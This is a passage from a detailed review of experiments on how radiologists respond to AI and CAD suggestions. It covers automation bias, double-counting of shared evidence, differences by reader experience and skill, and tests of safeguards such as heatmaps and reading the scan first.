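| They allow for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| They allow for overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 |

The first version fits the data much better than the other two. In it, radiologists gave their own view close to full weight and the AI about a quarter of the weight that would be correct if its evidence were independent. These weights would take the reader in the example above from 20% to 14%, which is too high whether the AI adds a ratio of 0.1 or 0.5.

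The evidence for signal dependence neglect goes beyond which version fits best. The researchers calculated that a reader who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the unaided readings. In those cases, seeing the AI prediction moved radiologists 4.2 points further from the standard, while an ideal reasoner would have moved 8.5 points closer. Some of the deterioration could again be drift, because the researchers used the unaided estimates to select these cases.

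The evidence for automation neglect, meaning that the radiologists specifically discounted the AI, is less secure. People use probability scales differently, and a radiologist who says "20%" may be describing patients of whom only 5% have the finding. When the researchers replaced the radiologists' unaided estimates with the rates at which such patients really had the finding, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the reader's own view, which is barely automation neglect by the paper's definition. The first version of the equation still fitted best, though all three fitted much less well than before, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that these radiologists counted shared evidence twice.

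It is also unclear why people sometimes underweight an AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), members of the public used AI probabilities to help them check whether statements were true. They also responded too little to the AI, but because they were overconfident in their own judgement, not because they gave the AI's evidence too little weight. The estimates in the table suggest that radiologists instead gave their own view roughly the right weight and the AI too little. Telling users that an AI is reliable might help if they undervalue its evidence, but probably not if they are overconfident in their own judgement.

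### An ideal reader can be misled too

A radiologist can make an error after bad advice from an AI without having trusted the AI too much, as the numbers in the example show.

If a reader gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% chance of disease and is right about the group, 200 have the disease and 800 do not. The reader orders a follow-up test whenever the chance is above 10%, so without AI all 1,000 get the test. The AI gives a reassuring output for 16 of the sick patients (8%) and 640 of the healthy ones (80%), again a ratio of 0.1. The chance of disease among these 656 patients is 2.4%, so an ideal reader clears them all. This spares 640 healthy people a test, but it also sends home 16 sick people whom the reader would have tested without AI.

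An experiment limited to those 16 patients would show an overturn rate of 100%, meaning that the reader abandoned a correct decision every time. Yet the reader did nothing wrong, because they could not tell the 16 patients from the 640.

If the AI result adds a likelihood ratio of only 0.5 to the radiologist's own reading, the correct estimated probability of disease is 11.1%, and an ideal reader still orders the test. A reader who counts the shared evidence twice arrives at 7.3% or 2.4% and clears patients who should have been tested. Clearing a sick patient after false reassurance from the AI can therefore be either a reasonable decision or a mistake. To tell which, researchers need to know how reliable the AI is and how much it adds to what the reader has already seen.

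The strength of the reader's own evidence also matters. If the reader had been 95% sure of disease, the reassuring output with a ratio of 0.1 would have lowered the estimate only to 66%, and the patient would still get the test. An ideal reader therefore follows bad advice on doubtful images but not on clear ones. So errors on cancers that radiologists almost always catch without AI, such as the four cancers in Bernstein and colleagues' Rhode Island experiment, are better evidence of automation bias than errors on cancers they often miss.

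### How underweighting fits with large harm

Radiologists in the Cologne and Rhode Island experiments made many more errors when the AI was wrong. This is compatible with a weight as low as 0.26, partly because the weight describes how radiologists respond to the AI across all cases, while those experiments focus on the cases where it was wrong.

Giving an extreme AI prediction even a small weight can cause harm. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 10%, and the AI puts it at 95%. If about 15% of patients have the finding and the AI's probabilities are accurate on average, the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of about 108. Full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to 92%. With the estimated weights, it would rise to 33%, more than three times the initial figure. If the patient is healthy, that increase could easily lead to a needless scan.

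Yu and colleagues found about this much harm in practice. They measured how far each estimate was from a reference probability on a 0-to-100 scale and grouped the results by how wrong the AI was.

| Size of the AI's error | Change in the radiologists' accuracy with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points better |
| 20–40 | 1.5 points worse |
| 40–60 | 3.6 points worse |
| 60–80 | 6.6 points worse |
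| Over 80 | 16.8 points worse |

Only 371 observations had errors over 80 points, compared with 176,130 observations in the top row. In total, the small improvements in the top row outweigh the damage in the bottom row by about 19 to 1. The overall effect was still close to zero because the errors in the middle rows also did harm. An experiment made up largely of cases like those in the bottom row would show severe harm that reporting only the average would hide.

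In all 371 of these observations, the AI had overestimated the probability. When the AI's prediction was 20 to 60 points too low, radiologists' estimates became 2 to 3 points more accurate, probably because their own estimates had been too high and the AI's prediction led them to lower them. In the mammography experiments, by contrast, a missing mark led readers to miss cancers. But Yu and colleagues measured the distance from a reference probability, which treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad and does not count missed disease separately.

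The form of the AI's output may also matter. CheXpert gave percentages, so a radiologist could see that a prediction of 45% was uncertain. The sham systems in Cologne and Rhode Island gave a category or a single word, which looks equally certain in every case. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to this kind of output in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They asked 377 Americans to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21. An AI then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participants could revise their estimates.

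People changed their estimates most when the verdict contradicted a firm opinion, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. By contrast, the radiologists' equation predicts that firm opinions are harder to shift. In it, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises an estimate of 50% to 91%, but an estimate of 2% only to 17%. Two other models fitted the average responses better, even for participants who had received information about the AI's accuracy. The participants were not experts, and they were guessing ages rather than making diagnoses. Still, the result suggests that the weight of 0.26 may not apply to radiologists who see only "Normal" or "Abnormal", and that such verdicts could mislead people most when they are confident and right.

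CheXpert made its errors itself, whereas experimenters planted the errors in the Cologne and Rhode Island studies. A real system's errors more often come with low confidence, and low-confidence errors influence radiologists less.

### Should the radiologist and the AI work separately?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction.

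The researchers calculated the best way to divide airspace opacity cases between radiologists and AI at different costs of a missed diagnosis, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. Even if a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The policy with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 per patient compared with having radiologists read every case. If the radiologists were ideal readers and a miss cost $10,000, the AI alone would handle only 21% of cases, and radiologists would use its predictions in the rest.

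The calculation treats each finding separately, but a radiologist examines the whole X-ray. If the AI has confidently ruled out an opacity, someone may still need to check the heart, the ribs and everything else, which would make the time saved much smaller. The researchers acknowledge that their approach suits patients whose doctor is asking about one particular finding.

The policy's preference for the AI also depends on the diagnostic standard, which was the average opinion of five specialists. If the AI is actually better than 43% of radiologists rather than 78%, fewer cases should presumably go to it alone. The standard is reasonable for comparing radiologists, but it is a weaker basis for removing them from a decision, because no one checked it against patients' later outcomes.

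Radiologists may also change their behavior under the new arrangement, for example by becoming more suspicious of the remaining cases once they know the AI has removed the easy ones. The experiment did not test this. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested for such changes in their fact-checking study. They estimated the best policy from a first round of data, then tried five policies on new decisions, and their predictions of accuracy were right to within 1.6 percentage points. Letting the AI decide when it was confident and people decide the rest worked well again, but showing people the AI's assessment of the cases left to them made almost no difference. This supports the radiology paper's conclusion about dividing cases between the AI and people more than its conclusion about hiding the AI's predictions.

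The best division of work may also depend on how good the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the radiologist's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who always counts shared evidence twice. If the overlap is small, assistance helps even when the AI is imperfect. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm, a better one helps, and a very good one should decide alone. With high overlap, assistance is never the best option. CheXpert dates from 2019, and radiologists might gain more from a newer system. In this model, though, every sufficiently good AI should decide alone unless people learn to use it better.

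Another response is to correct the mistake instead of working around it. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training people to combine probabilities, or training AI systems to focus on what the reader is not already looking at. The second idea would address signal dependence neglect directly, because the AI's evidence would then be nearly as independent of the reader's own as readers assume. Such a system might perform worse on its own but help readers more.

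Radiologists might also improve with practice, which an experiment with at most four sessions could not show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They clearly came to give the AI more weight, but the falling rejection rate alone cannot show whether they had learned when it was right or had become less inclined to question it.

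## How far experience and skill protect a reader

Averages for a whole group of radiologists can hide differences between beginners and experts. The Cologne and Munich experiments compared readers by experience. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a third such experiment, in Milan, in which researchers secretly shifted some of an AI system's BI-RADS categories by one step. The Nottingham experiment made no such comparison, but most of its readers had many years' experience. The table gives the number of readers in brackets.

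| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne | Correct BI-RADS categories when the AI was wrong | 19.8% (11) | 24.8% (11) | 45.5% (5) |
| Milan | Wrong suggestions that readers followed | 41.7% (2) | 36.7% (2) | 30.0% (2) |
| Munich | False aneurysm marks that readers firmly dismissed | 23% with AI, 63% without (3) | 47% with AI, 60% without (3) | 63% with AI, 63% without (3) |
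| Nottingham | Cancers recalled when the AI had missed them | – | – | 39% with AI, 71% without (10) |

More experienced readers did better in all three comparisons, but by very different amounts. In Munich, false marks had no measurable effect on the neuroradiologists as a group. In Cologne, the experts misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms, and in Milan, the two most experienced readers followed almost a third of the wrong suggestions.

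The Milan result is the weakest evidence of a gradient. The published totals imply that each group made 60 of these readings and followed the AI in 25, 22 and 18 of them. A difference of seven readings between two pairs of people could easily be chance. The Cologne evidence is firmer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* reports that the least and most experienced groups differed by a statistically significant amount in how strongly they leaned towards the AI's suggestion.

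Years of practice do not explain why the Munich experts did so much better than the Nottingham readers. According to *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, the three Munich neuroradiologists had 4, 6 and 14 years' experience in their specialty, while the median Nottingham reader had 14 years. The type of AI error may matter more, since the Munich readers had to reject false marks, whereas the Nottingham readers did worse on cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

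The four groups of most experienced readers contain only 20 people in total. In Gaube and colleagues' much larger chest X-ray experiment, the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was about as large for 138 radiologists as for 127 doctors from other specialties, even though training in radiology should matter more in reading a chest X-ray than a few extra years of practice.

### Resistance or a better starting point

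Experts can be right more often than beginners after wrong advice without being any better at resisting it. If wrong advice makes both an expert and a beginner abandon half of their correct answers, and never leads either to correct a mistake, the expert still ends up with more correct answers because they started with more.

| Reader | Right without AI | Correct answers abandoned | Right with wrong advice | Accuracy lost |
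|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | Half | 40% | 40 points |
| Beginner | 40% | Half | 20% | 20 points |

The expert ends up right twice as often, which looks like resistance to the AI, but has also lost twice as much accuracy. The same effect could explain part of the Cologne gradient, because the researchers did not measure how well each group would have graded the mammograms without AI. The Milan figures may have a similar weakness, since a less skilled reader is more likely to choose the wrong category whether or not the AI suggests it.

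The Munich study provides better evidence that experience itself helped, because the three groups did almost equally well without AI and differed only when they could see the AI's marks. But each group had only three readers.

### Skilled readers in the British CAD trial

Experience is only a rough guide to skill. Measuring readers' accuracy without software is more direct. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) did this with data from the British CAD trial in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, and found that the software seemed to hinder the most skilled readers.

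All 50 readers had assessed the trial's 180 mammograms both with and without CAD. Sixty of the mammograms showed cancer. Screening had detected 40 of these cancers and missed 20 that, according to experts who later reviewed the same mammograms, readers should have caught.

Povyakalo and colleagues measured each reader's skill from the readings without CAD, using the score that Alberdi and colleagues call "effectiveness":

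skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, averaging 0.57. Each cancer also had a difficulty score, the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Eighteen cancers scored 0 because every reader recalled them.

The researchers then used regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome depends on several factors at once. They fitted one formula to the readings without CAD and another to the readings with it. Each formula estimated the probability that a reader of a given skill would recall a woman whose cancer was of a given difficulty. The fitting procedure started with an empty formula and added skill, difficulty or a combination of the two only when this improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Both final formulas included combined terms, which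 means that the effect of a cancer's difficulty depended on who was reading. The estimated effect of CAD is the difference between the two formulas:

impact = probability of recall with CAD − probability of recall without CAD

The largest estimated gain from CAD was for a reader with a skill score of 0.51 examining a cancer that 28% of readers had missed. The estimated probability of recall rose from 66% to 75% with CAD. The largest loss was for a reader with a score of 0.76 examining a cancer that half the readers had missed, where the probability fell from 74% to 51%. Only one of the 50 readers scored above 0.75, so the second estimate depends heavily on that reader.

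To check the formulas against the readers' actual decisions, the researchers divided the readers into the six who scored at least 0.65 and the other 44. They also divided the cancers into the 15 that at least half the readers had missed and the other 45. They report significant changes for two of the four combinations of reader group and cancer group.

| Readers and cancers | Sensitivity without CAD | Change with CAD | 95% confidence interval |
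|---|---|---|---|
| 6 most skilled readers, 15 hardest cancers | 40.4% | −14.5 points | −25.7 to −3.4 |
| 44 other readers, 45 easier cancers | 89.8% | +1.6 points | +0.3 to +2.8 |

With CAD, the six skilled readers recalled about 13 fewer cancers in 89 readings than without it, and the other readers recalled about 32 more in 1,977. The original trial had found no average effect, and no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that the gains and losses cancelled out. They found the same pattern when they fitted formulas directly to the decisions that changed, separating cancers that a reader recalled only with CAD from those recalled only without it.

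However, the second analysis used the same data, so it is not independent confirmation. The researchers also chose where to divide the readers after seeing where the formulas showed gains and losses, which makes a difference easier to find. The confidence intervals do not account for that choice.

Chance could also have made the six readers look more skilled than they were. Without CAD, they recalled 40% of the hardest cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers, but the researchers used these same readings to select the six. If their advantage on the hardest cancers was entirely due to chance, they would have recalled only about 29% on a second reading, even without CAD. That would explain 11 of the 14.5 points.

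The researchers thought this problem had little influence because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. Readers seem to have earned high scores mainly by clearing healthy women correctly, rather than by luck in detecting cancers. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage, but it could explain some of it. A better test would use one set of mammograms to identify the skilled readers and another to measure how CAD affected them.

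It is also unclear whether CAD's mistakes caused the harm. The software had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 hardest cancers, which suggests that missing marks misled the skilled readers. But when the researchers separated the cancers CAD had marked correctly from those it had not, the change in these readers' sensitivity was not statistically significant for either group. The paper's counts also disagree, with one table listing 45 correctly marked cancers and another implying 41, so it is uncertain how many of the hardest cancers CAD failed to mark correctly.

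The regression makes the explanation even less clear. Among cancers grouped by how they were marked, the largest estimated loss was on correctly marked ones, where the best reader's probability of recall fell from 71% to 28%. The largest loss on wrongly marked cancers was 16 points. Skilled readers might dismiss a correct prompt because so many prompts are false, but this would not explain why they did worse than without any prompt. The estimate may reflect a few unusual decisions by one reader.

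Another analysis of the same trial suggests that skill does protect against some of CAD's errors. According to a 2008 conference report by AuntMinnieEurope, Alberdi and colleagues' study of the readers' paper reports indicated that readers who were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue without CAD were less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks. Both analyses could be right if skilled readers reject false marks well but still miss difficult cancers when using CAD, which would resemble the contrast between Munich and Nottingham.

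### Experience and the benefit from AI

Yu and colleagues tested the value of experience in a much larger group, 140 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. Of these, 107 each read X-rays from 30 patients with AI and from 30 others without it. The other 33 each read X-rays from 60 patients both with and without AI. For 15 findings, the researchers calculated how much closer each radiologist's probabilities were to the specialist panel's with AI than without it.

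The effect varied between radiologists, from a loss of about 1.3 points to a gain of about 1.4 on a 100-point scale. Among the 136 radiologists who answered a survey, the half with more than six years' experience did not benefit significantly more or less, on average, than the other half. Neither specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI before made a significant difference.

Combining the three characteristics did not help predict who would benefit. The radiologists whom the combined model predicted would benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. When the researchers instead divided radiologists by their actual results, corrected for random variation, one half gained 0.47 points and the other lost 0.36. So the differences between radiologists appear to be real, but their professional background did not predict them.

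Unaided accuracy was also a poor predictor of how much AI would change a radiologist's performance. When Yu and colleagues measured accuracy and benefit on the same patients, each additional point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.36 points of benefit from AI. This was mostly the effect of luck evening out on a second reading, which could also affect the CAD analysis. When they measured accuracy on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Skill was still valuable, because radiologists who were more accurate alone remained more accurate with AI.

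These results do not rule out that experience protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. Yu and colleagues measured the net benefit from all the AI's predictions, most of which were fairly accurate. A net benefit of zero could mean that a radiologist ignored the AI, or that the gains from good predictions equalled the losses from bad ones. They also showed that larger AI errors did more harm, but they calculated this for all the radiologists together. To find out whether experience protects readers, they would need to compare experienced and inexperienced radiologists on the predictions that were badly wrong.

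The systematic review *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* found that less experienced doctors gained more from AI in some studies and more experienced doctors gained more in others. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then 50 others with it. Average scores started just under 600 in each group and rose by 20 points for junior doctors, 25 for the middle group and 17 for senior doctors. The rise was similar at every level of seniority, but it is poor evidence that AI helped, because the second set may have been easier.

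In some recent studies, less specialised readers gained more from AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. In a Singapore experiment, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI increased agreement among readers at every level, most of all among junior residents. This doesn't show that they became more accurate, because residents who all copied the same wrong suggestion would also agree.

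Less skilled readers can benefit more from AI and also show more automation bias, because someone who relies heavily on an AI gains more when it is right and loses more when it is wrong. The Munich trainees, for example, found more real aneurysms with AI but also suspected more aneurysms that were not there.

### Why skill might protect a reader

A skilled reader can be harder to mislead without being more sceptical of the AI. In the updating equation that Agarwal and colleagues used, the same AI output is less likely to overturn a firm judgement than a doubtful one. An expert who can see that a mass is almost certainly cancer will still recall the woman after the AI has classed her as normal, while a beginner who is unsure may not, even if both give the AI's evidence the same weight.

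Skill would then protect readers well on clear cases but poorly on cancers so faint that even an expert is unsure. The loss among the most skilled readers in the CAD trial fits this pattern because it was concentrated in the hardest cancers, although the doubts about that result apply here too.

Confidence may also protect readers. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced readers in Cologne were less confident in their BI-RADS ratings than the other two groups, which the researchers thought might make them more vulnerable to wrong suggestions. Among the nine readers in Munich, those with more neuroradiology experience gave fewer uncertain ratings and were more accurate. Because experience and confidence rose together, the study cannot show which of the two accounted for the greater accuracy.

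A reader who was certain in one session could still be influenced by the AI in another. In Munich, most of the ratings that rose with AI were for artery segments that the same reader had called certainly normal without it. This is less surprising because readers had given that rating to 56 of the 90 falsely marked segments, and as the lowest on the scale, it could only stay the same or rise.

A confident reader may also reject good advice. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* suggests that radiologists in one experiment failed to improve with AI because they were confident in their own abilities, not because they distrusted the system. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes another experiment, in which AI annotations significantly improved the accuracy of doctors from other specialties but helped radiologists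 only slightly. Radiologists may also have gained less because they needed less help.

### Why it might not

Experts make more correct judgements that wrong advice could overturn. A wrong "normal" verdict can make an expert miss a cancer, but it cannot worsen the decision of a beginner who would have missed the cancer anyway. In the CAD trial, the six most skilled readers made 36 correct recalls of the hardest cancers in 89 readings. At the other readers' rate, there would have been about 26. Wrong advice could therefore reduce experts' accuracy as much as beginners', even if it persuaded experts less often.

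As the work becomes routine, readers can also leave themselves less time to disagree with the AI. RSNA reports that both inexperienced and experienced readers in Cologne became faster during the experiment. In earlier research cited in the Singapore paper, radiologists who reached the right decision despite a wrong AI suggestion took an average of 89 seconds, compared with 79 seconds across all tasks. Some of these cases may have taken longer because they were difficult, but rejecting a suggestion does take some effort, and a radiologist hurrying through a long list may not make it every time.

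Faster reading is not necessarily careless, though. In Munich, the trainees read 28% faster with AI and the middle group 19% faster. The neuroradiologists sped up by a similar amount but did not accept more of the false marks as a result. Speed is probably more dangerous when the software has marked nothing.

Long experience with a reliable system may make radiologists trust it too much. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* reports the Cologne researchers' worry that radiologists who had built up trust might "stop critically engaging with the AI results". The researchers gave their readers only ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, while a radiologist who has used a good product for years will have seen thousands.

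Readers can lose trust in an AI that is obviously poor. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. Each participant judged three examinations, first alone and then with the AI's output. Trust in the AI fell during the study in both groups, even though the researchers never revealed the correct diagnoses. AI feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

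A good commercial product gives users far fewer reasons for doubt. If it makes a serious mistake in one examination out of 500, a radiologist who reads 100 examinations a week will encounter such a mistake about once every five weeks. If the mistake is a missed cancer, the software may appear to have been right until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

Experience reading scans makes a radiologist better at spotting a wrong suggestion, but experience using the software may make the same radiologist less likely to look for one. The experiments in the table grouped readers by their experience reading scans. In a hospital that has used AI for years, the most senior radiologists may have a great deal of both kinds of experience.

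## Explanations, warnings, reading order and records as safeguards

A hospital can change what its AI software displays, when radiologists see the output, what they know about its mistakes and what stays on file afterwards. Researchers have tested each of these as a safeguard against wrong suggestions, some with radiologists and others with people who had no training in mammography. For reading order and warnings, the results were more encouraging among the untrained participants.

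### Heatmaps in Milan

The largest improvement among radiologists came in the Milan experiment by Filippo Pesapane and his colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology. According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half showing cancer, in three sessions at least a month apart. They first read alone, then with an AI system's BI-RADS categories, and finally with the categories and a heatmap. The heatmaps, made with a technique called Grad-CAM, coloured the areas that most influenced the AI's output. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the categories by one step, enough to mislead a reader but not to look absurd.

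For half of the altered mammograms, the radiologist saw the AI's category before making any assessment. For the other half, the radiologist gave an assessment first and could revise it after seeing the AI's category. The six readers made 180 readings of each kind per session.

| When readers saw the wrong category | Misled without heatmap | Misled with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before their own decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
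| After their own decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

In the first row, "misled" means the reader followed the wrong category, and in the second it means the reader changed a correct answer towards that category.

Experience made about as much difference when the category came second as when it came first. Without heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed wrong categories that came second in 38.3% of cases, the middle pair in 35.0% and the most experienced pair in 28.3%. Heatmaps helped the least experienced pair most, reducing the share of wrong categories that pair followed from 41.7% to 20.0% when the category came first. The most experienced pair still followed wrong categories in about one reading in six.

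The heatmaps may not explain all of the improvement, because the session with them always came last. The radiologists were then seeing each mammogram for the third time and had already used an AI that was wrong in almost a third of cases. They may have remembered some of their earlier answers or grown warier of the AI. They had not grown so wary that they ignored good advice, since their accuracy on the unaltered cases was 90.1% with heatmaps and 86.2% without AI. Repetition could explain that gain too. To separate the effect of heatmaps from that of repetition, the researchers would have needed another group that used the AI twice without heatmaps.

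The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the first row, the odds of following a wrong category fell from 65:115 to 32:148, an odds ratio of 0.38. The researchers' adjusted statistical model gives 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.71 that excludes 0.38. An odds ratio of 0.56 would mean a fall from 36% to about 24%, instead of 18%. The second row has a similar discrepancy, with 0.41 from the counts and 0.61 from the model. It is odd that the model's ratios are closer to 1, because allowing for differences between readers and images usually moves the ratio further from 1 when the same people read the same images in both sessions. The interval is also about half as wide as expected from 360 readings, so the model may have included other readings.

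### Explanations that did not reduce errors

A larger experiment found no benefit from heatmaps. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues asked 92 radiologists, about a third of them in Europe and the rest in Iran, to grade both breasts in 15 mammograms. Eight of the AI's 30 suggested grades were wrong, four too high and four too low. One group could open only the suggested grade. A second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a chart of how much each feature, such as the shape of a mass, had supposedly contributed. Overall, radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The three groups did not differ significantly in their errors.

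The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one, often before looking at the AI's category. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the experiment is a poor test of charts.

The study could also have missed a modest benefit from heatmaps. Its 92 radiologists were divided among seven groups of about 13, four of which tested attitudes to AI. When the researchers compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, they averaged errors in a way that let grades that were too high cancel out grades that were too low. If they compared the groups in the same way, a heatmap that reduced both kinds of error equally would have seemed to have no effect. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so they were less specialised than the radiologists in Milan.

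Researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. They tested 220 American doctors, including 132 radiologists, and most of the doctors were still in training. The eight cases came from Gaube and colleagues' earlier experiment, and each doctor again got wrong advice on two of them, chosen at random. A "local" explanation was a box around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. A "global" explanation was a typical example of the suggested disease, shown beside the patient's X-ray.

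| Explanation | Correct diagnoses with right advice | Correct diagnoses with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Local (box) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (typical example) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes made right advice more useful but did not make wrong advice less harmful, and the small difference under wrong advice could easily be chance. Every doctor saw one kind of explanation or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than none. Radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment rejected the wrong advice about half the time. The figures here are lower, probably because these doctors had to give the right diagnosis rather than just reject the wrong one.

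Doctors also accepted advice more quickly when it came with a box. The researchers combined agreement and speed into a score they call "simple trust", and boxes raised it whether the advice was right or wrong. The doctors did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so a hospital could not detect this effect by asking its staff about the display.

Each suggestion also came with a confidence figure, which the researchers chose at random between 65% and 94%, so it did not indicate whether the suggestion was right. An accurate confidence figure might warn readers of likely errors, but this experiment could not test that.

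### When a heatmap exposes an error

The source of the heatmaps may explain why they seemed to help in Milan. The researchers changed the AI's category but apparently left its heatmap unchanged. A radiologist who saw a suspicious category next to a heatmap that highlighted nothing worrying had a reason to doubt the category. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists prepared an explanation for each diagnosis, including the false ones, so the explanations for false diagnoses supported the errors. Real AI systems are more like the Johns Hopkins case, because the same calculation produces both the diagnosis and the heatmap. If this is the reason for the difference between the two studies, heatmaps would expose fewer errors in a clinic than they did in Milan.

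Even an explanation that supports an error can help if it gives the reader something to check, as the false aneurysm marks did for the neuroradiologists in Munich. Two of the Johns Hopkins cases suggest that the effect can go either way. In one, the advice was a lung nodule when the patient had a broken rib, and 6 of 27 doctors shown a box made the right diagnosis, compared with 2 of 31 shown a typical example. In the other, the advice was pneumonia when the chest was normal, and 6 of 28 doctors shown a box were right, compared with 11 of 28 shown a typical example. The box may have helped doctors see that there was no nodule in the first case, but it may have made them more willing to see pneumonia in a faint shadow in the second. With so few doctors, both differences could also be due to chance.

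Heatmaps are less useful when the AI misses a cancer. The cancer looks the same on the heatmap as healthy tissue, and a highlighted area elsewhere may draw the reader away from it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues mention this risk and two others. Readers may take a sophisticated display as a sign that the system is sound, or use the heatmap selectively to justify a decision they already intended to make.

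Heatmaps can mislead even when shown without a diagnosis. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, student and qualified radiographers generally became less accurate when they saw the AI's heatmap, then more accurate again when they also saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence.

Some evidence favours explanations. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit among four radiologists who classified 200 suspicious findings as benign or malignant. But an explanation can raise overall accuracy just by making good advice more persuasive, as the boxes at Johns Hopkins did, so such results don't show that explanations protect readers from bad advice.

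### Reading the scan first

Pesapane and his colleagues suggest that radiologists should read each scan and record their first impression before they see the AI's output. Their results give little support for reading first. Wrong AI categories misled readers in 36.1% of cases when the AI came first and 33.9% when it came second, a difference of four readings out of 180. Reading first may not have helped at all, because the 36.1% probably includes some readers who would have chosen the wrong category anyway, while the 33.9% counts only those who moved away from a correct answer.

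Reading first did better in a University of Warwick study, but the participants were not radiologists. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, taught 20 people with an average age of 19 to recognise four cancers. They then searched 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions. In each set, 100 mammograms had one of the cancers pasted in. A prompt marked the cancer correctly on 60 of these and appeared in the wrong place on 20, while the other 20 had no prompt. In one condition, the prompts appeared with the mammogram. In the other, participants searched and answered first, then saw the prompts and answered again.

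Participants who searched before seeing the prompts missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the prompts were there from the start, and had about as many false alarms. The improvement came mainly from cancers with a prompt in the wrong place. For cancers with no prompt, the order made no significant difference. When the prompt was correct, participants who searched first missed more cancers (11%, compared with 6%). Kunar suggests that they had committed to their first answer and were more willing to dismiss a prompt that contradicted it.

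This pattern is awkward for breast screening because reading first did not help with unmarked cancers, which seem to have caused the most trouble in the London experiments. The loss on correctly marked cancers also matters more as software improves. If a product correctly marks 90 of every 100 cancers, a five-point loss on those would mean 4.5 more missed cancers, and reading first would have to prevent 4.5 misses among the other ten to break even.

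There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to radiologists. The participants spent little more than a second on their first search and about half a second on their second, while the Nottingham readers typically took 25 seconds or more over a mammogram. Kunar's approach also assumes that experts and novices search images in much the same way. That may be true of how a bright red box draws the eye, but radiologists also have to judge whether a faint density is cancer, and these participants had only four examples to recognise.

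Readers who know that prompts will follow may also search less thoroughly at first. Kunar cites a 2019 eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image before seeing prompts than they did when working without software.

Another possibility is to show prompts only on request. In a separate experiment, Kunar let participants choose whether to see prompts after their first search, and they chose to see them in 34% of cases. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when prompts appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 30%. In the second Nijmegen experiment, which tested radiologists, they seemed to lose fewer recalls of low-scoring cancers when marks were shown on request than when everything was displayed at once, but the difference was not statistically significant.

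### Warnings and error rates

There is no good evidence that radiologists benefit from reminders that the software makes mistakes. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had some participants watch a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls or both, while another group watched no video. The groups' errors did not differ significantly, although the earlier doubts about small groups and scoring also apply to this result.

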